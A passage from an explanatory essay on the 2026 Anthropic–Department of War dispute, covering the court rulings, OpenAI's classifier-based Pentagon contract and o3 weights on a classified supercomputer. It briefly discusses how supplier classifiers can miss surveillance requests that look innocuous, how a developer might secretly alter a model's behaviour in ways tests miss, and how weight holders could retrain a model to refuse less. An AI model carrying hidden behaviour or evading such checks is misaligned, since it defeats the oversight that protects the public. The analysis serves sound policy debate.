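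Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The switch that Anthropic did not have

The department's written case originally rested largely on the claim that Anthropic had technical control over Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model once it was running on the department's systems, and the government offered no evidence to contradict this. Anthropic could only supply a new model, which the department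 and its cloud providers would test before using.

The government then changed its argument. It told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead secretly alter a future version. This risk is more plausible, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, but the department conceded that any supplier's model carries it. The government considered Anthropic different because it did not trust the company.

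Michael also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. If so, the department had a reasonable practical objection, because it might have had to wait for a supplier's approval during an attack. If no one had answered the call, the department would have lacked contractual permission, but Claude would have kept running.

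### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different statutes. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the statute in her case was aimed at covert sabotage, not at open disagreement over contract terms. She also cited an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract.

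The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the second statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, it upheld the exclusion of Claude by a vote of 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

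On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

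The dispute was over how severely the government could punish a supplier for insisting on restrictions. Neither court had to decide whether the department must accept them, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, so keeping even an unenforceable contract term may now be very expensive for a supplier.

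### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Yet OpenAI says it has three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

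OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes technical limits. The department can use the models only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. This software includes classifiers, which check requests or answers for forbidden content. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI also said that it keeps "full discretion" over this software and that some of its security-cleared staff are involved. The magazine added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

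By this description, OpenAI has more technical power over the department's use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That is odd, given that Hegseth had objected strongly to suppliers having a veto. Perhaps the department cared more about the contract's wording, or about Anthropic's public criticism, than about who could block a request.

To see how the different kinds of limit would work, suppose a military analyst wants to combine purchased location records into profiles of a million Americans.

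A contract that bans mass surveillance forbids a department from using a model to analyse purchased location data on Americans, but the model may do it anyway, and a supplier that can't see the prompts won't find out. Under a clause allowing all lawful uses, the department can do this if its lawyers think the purchase and the analysis are legal. A classifier run by the supplier could block the request, but only if it detects the surveillance. A request to merge two tables of coordinates looks much the same whether the coordinates belong to Americans or to delivery trucks.

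The limits also differ in who can change them. Changing a contractual ban takes the agreement of both sides, at least until the agency finds another supplier. A "lawful use" clause changes in effect whenever the law does, without either side signing anything. Congress can change what it allows by passing a bill, and the department can often do so by revising an internal policy or adopting a new interpretation. The supplier can make its classifier stricter or switch it off on its own, and the public would probably never know.

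OpenAI has said that its Pentagon contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. This is a sensible precaution, but government lawyers could still change how they interpret the rules. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that the guardrails are based largely on existing regulations and the Pentagon's own policies.

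OpenAI and Anthropic have criticised each other's approach. In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, OpenAI said that other AI labs had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. That is true of Anthropic's two prohibitions. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, but nobody has published a test that would prove him wrong. In such a test, people with the right clearance would send forbidden requests through the department's own accounts and count how many OpenAI's software stopped.

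### Weights on a classified supercomputer

An agency that runs a model on its own hardware can avoid safeguards like OpenAI's classifiers. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In early 2025 the laboratory and OpenAI agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory shares with two other national laboratories. Venado then moved to a classified network and was running o3 by 28 August 2025, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced.

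The announcement implies that a copy of o3's weights was on a government machine, at least while the model was in use. The model ran on Venado's own NVIDIA chips, and a computer cannot run a model without its weights.

The arrangement benefits both sides. Scientists can ask about secret work without sending it to a company's servers, and a weapons laboratory probably guards its computers better than most businesses do. But each copy of the model adds more insiders. The security of OpenAI's model now depends partly on the laboratory's administrators, whom OpenAI did not hire and cannot dismiss.

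Confidential computing could in principle hide the weights from those administrators, with OpenAI holding the key. That protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine, and an agency with its own laboratory has the time and equipment to try. OpenAI could also disable the model by refusing to release the key after a restart. A laboratory that depended on the model for urgent work might not accept giving its supplier that power, which is the kind of control Hegseth feared.

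Without such protection, three things still restrain the agency. The contract and the law continue to apply, though the company may be unable to detect a breach. The model may refuse some requests because of its training, but whoever holds the weights can train it further to refuse less. The company can also decline to supply the next model. This may be the most effective restraint because models become outdated quickly. By late 2026, o3 was far behind the best models. But withholding a new model takes months to have an effect, and the agency keeps the old copy.

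Claude Gov had moved some way towards this arrangement. Anthropic provided the model, and its partners and the department handled everything after that. Because Anthropic no longer had control, it had good evidence in court that it could not sabotage an operation, but it also could not have stopped the department from using Claude to spy on Americans.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's case starts from democratic authority. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can restrict the military by law, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects when a supplier of critical systems keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't plan around a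 tool that might become unavailable.

The objection to supplier-controlled technical switches is persuasive. A false alarm from a supplier's classifier could block an urgent request for help defending a ship, and the people on board would have no say in how sensitive the classifier was. AI companies can also revise their own rules at any time, so a general who accepted a supplier's restrictions in January might face different ones in June.

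That argument is less persuasive about a written prohibition that both sides can read before signing. The department could decline Anthropic's terms and buy from another vendor, and Hegseth himself said there were many. Elected officials would still decide what the military does, but they couldn't require a particular company to help on any terms they choose unless Congress had given them that power.

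The surveillance record is the best argument for letting suppliers insist on limits. Agencies often decide in secret what counts as "lawful," which makes the word a weaker limit than it sounds. The NSA's lawyers persuaded themselves that a court's rule on phone records covered only "archived" data, and the mistake lasted more than two years. The public still can't read the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on search filters. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT add that agencies look for loopholes in privacy law and that the means of enforcing it are weak.

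AI also removes a practical limit that was never written into law, which is the number of people available to read messages. Suppose an analyst can read 200 messages an hour. A million messages would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A thousand copies of a model, each reading one message per second, would finish in about 17 minutes. A search that was lawful when an agency had only enough analysts to run it on a few hundred people may stay lawful when AI lets the agency run it on everybody.

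None of this makes AI companies good guardians of privacy. They want government contracts, and the next supplier may ask for fewer restrictions. The surveillance record supports control by someone outside the agency, and a legislature or a court is better placed to provide it than a vendor. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applied only to Claude, and only for as long as the department kept using it. A statute against mass surveillance would apply to every company's models, including copies an agency runs on its own machines, but someone independent would still have to check that the agency obeyed it.
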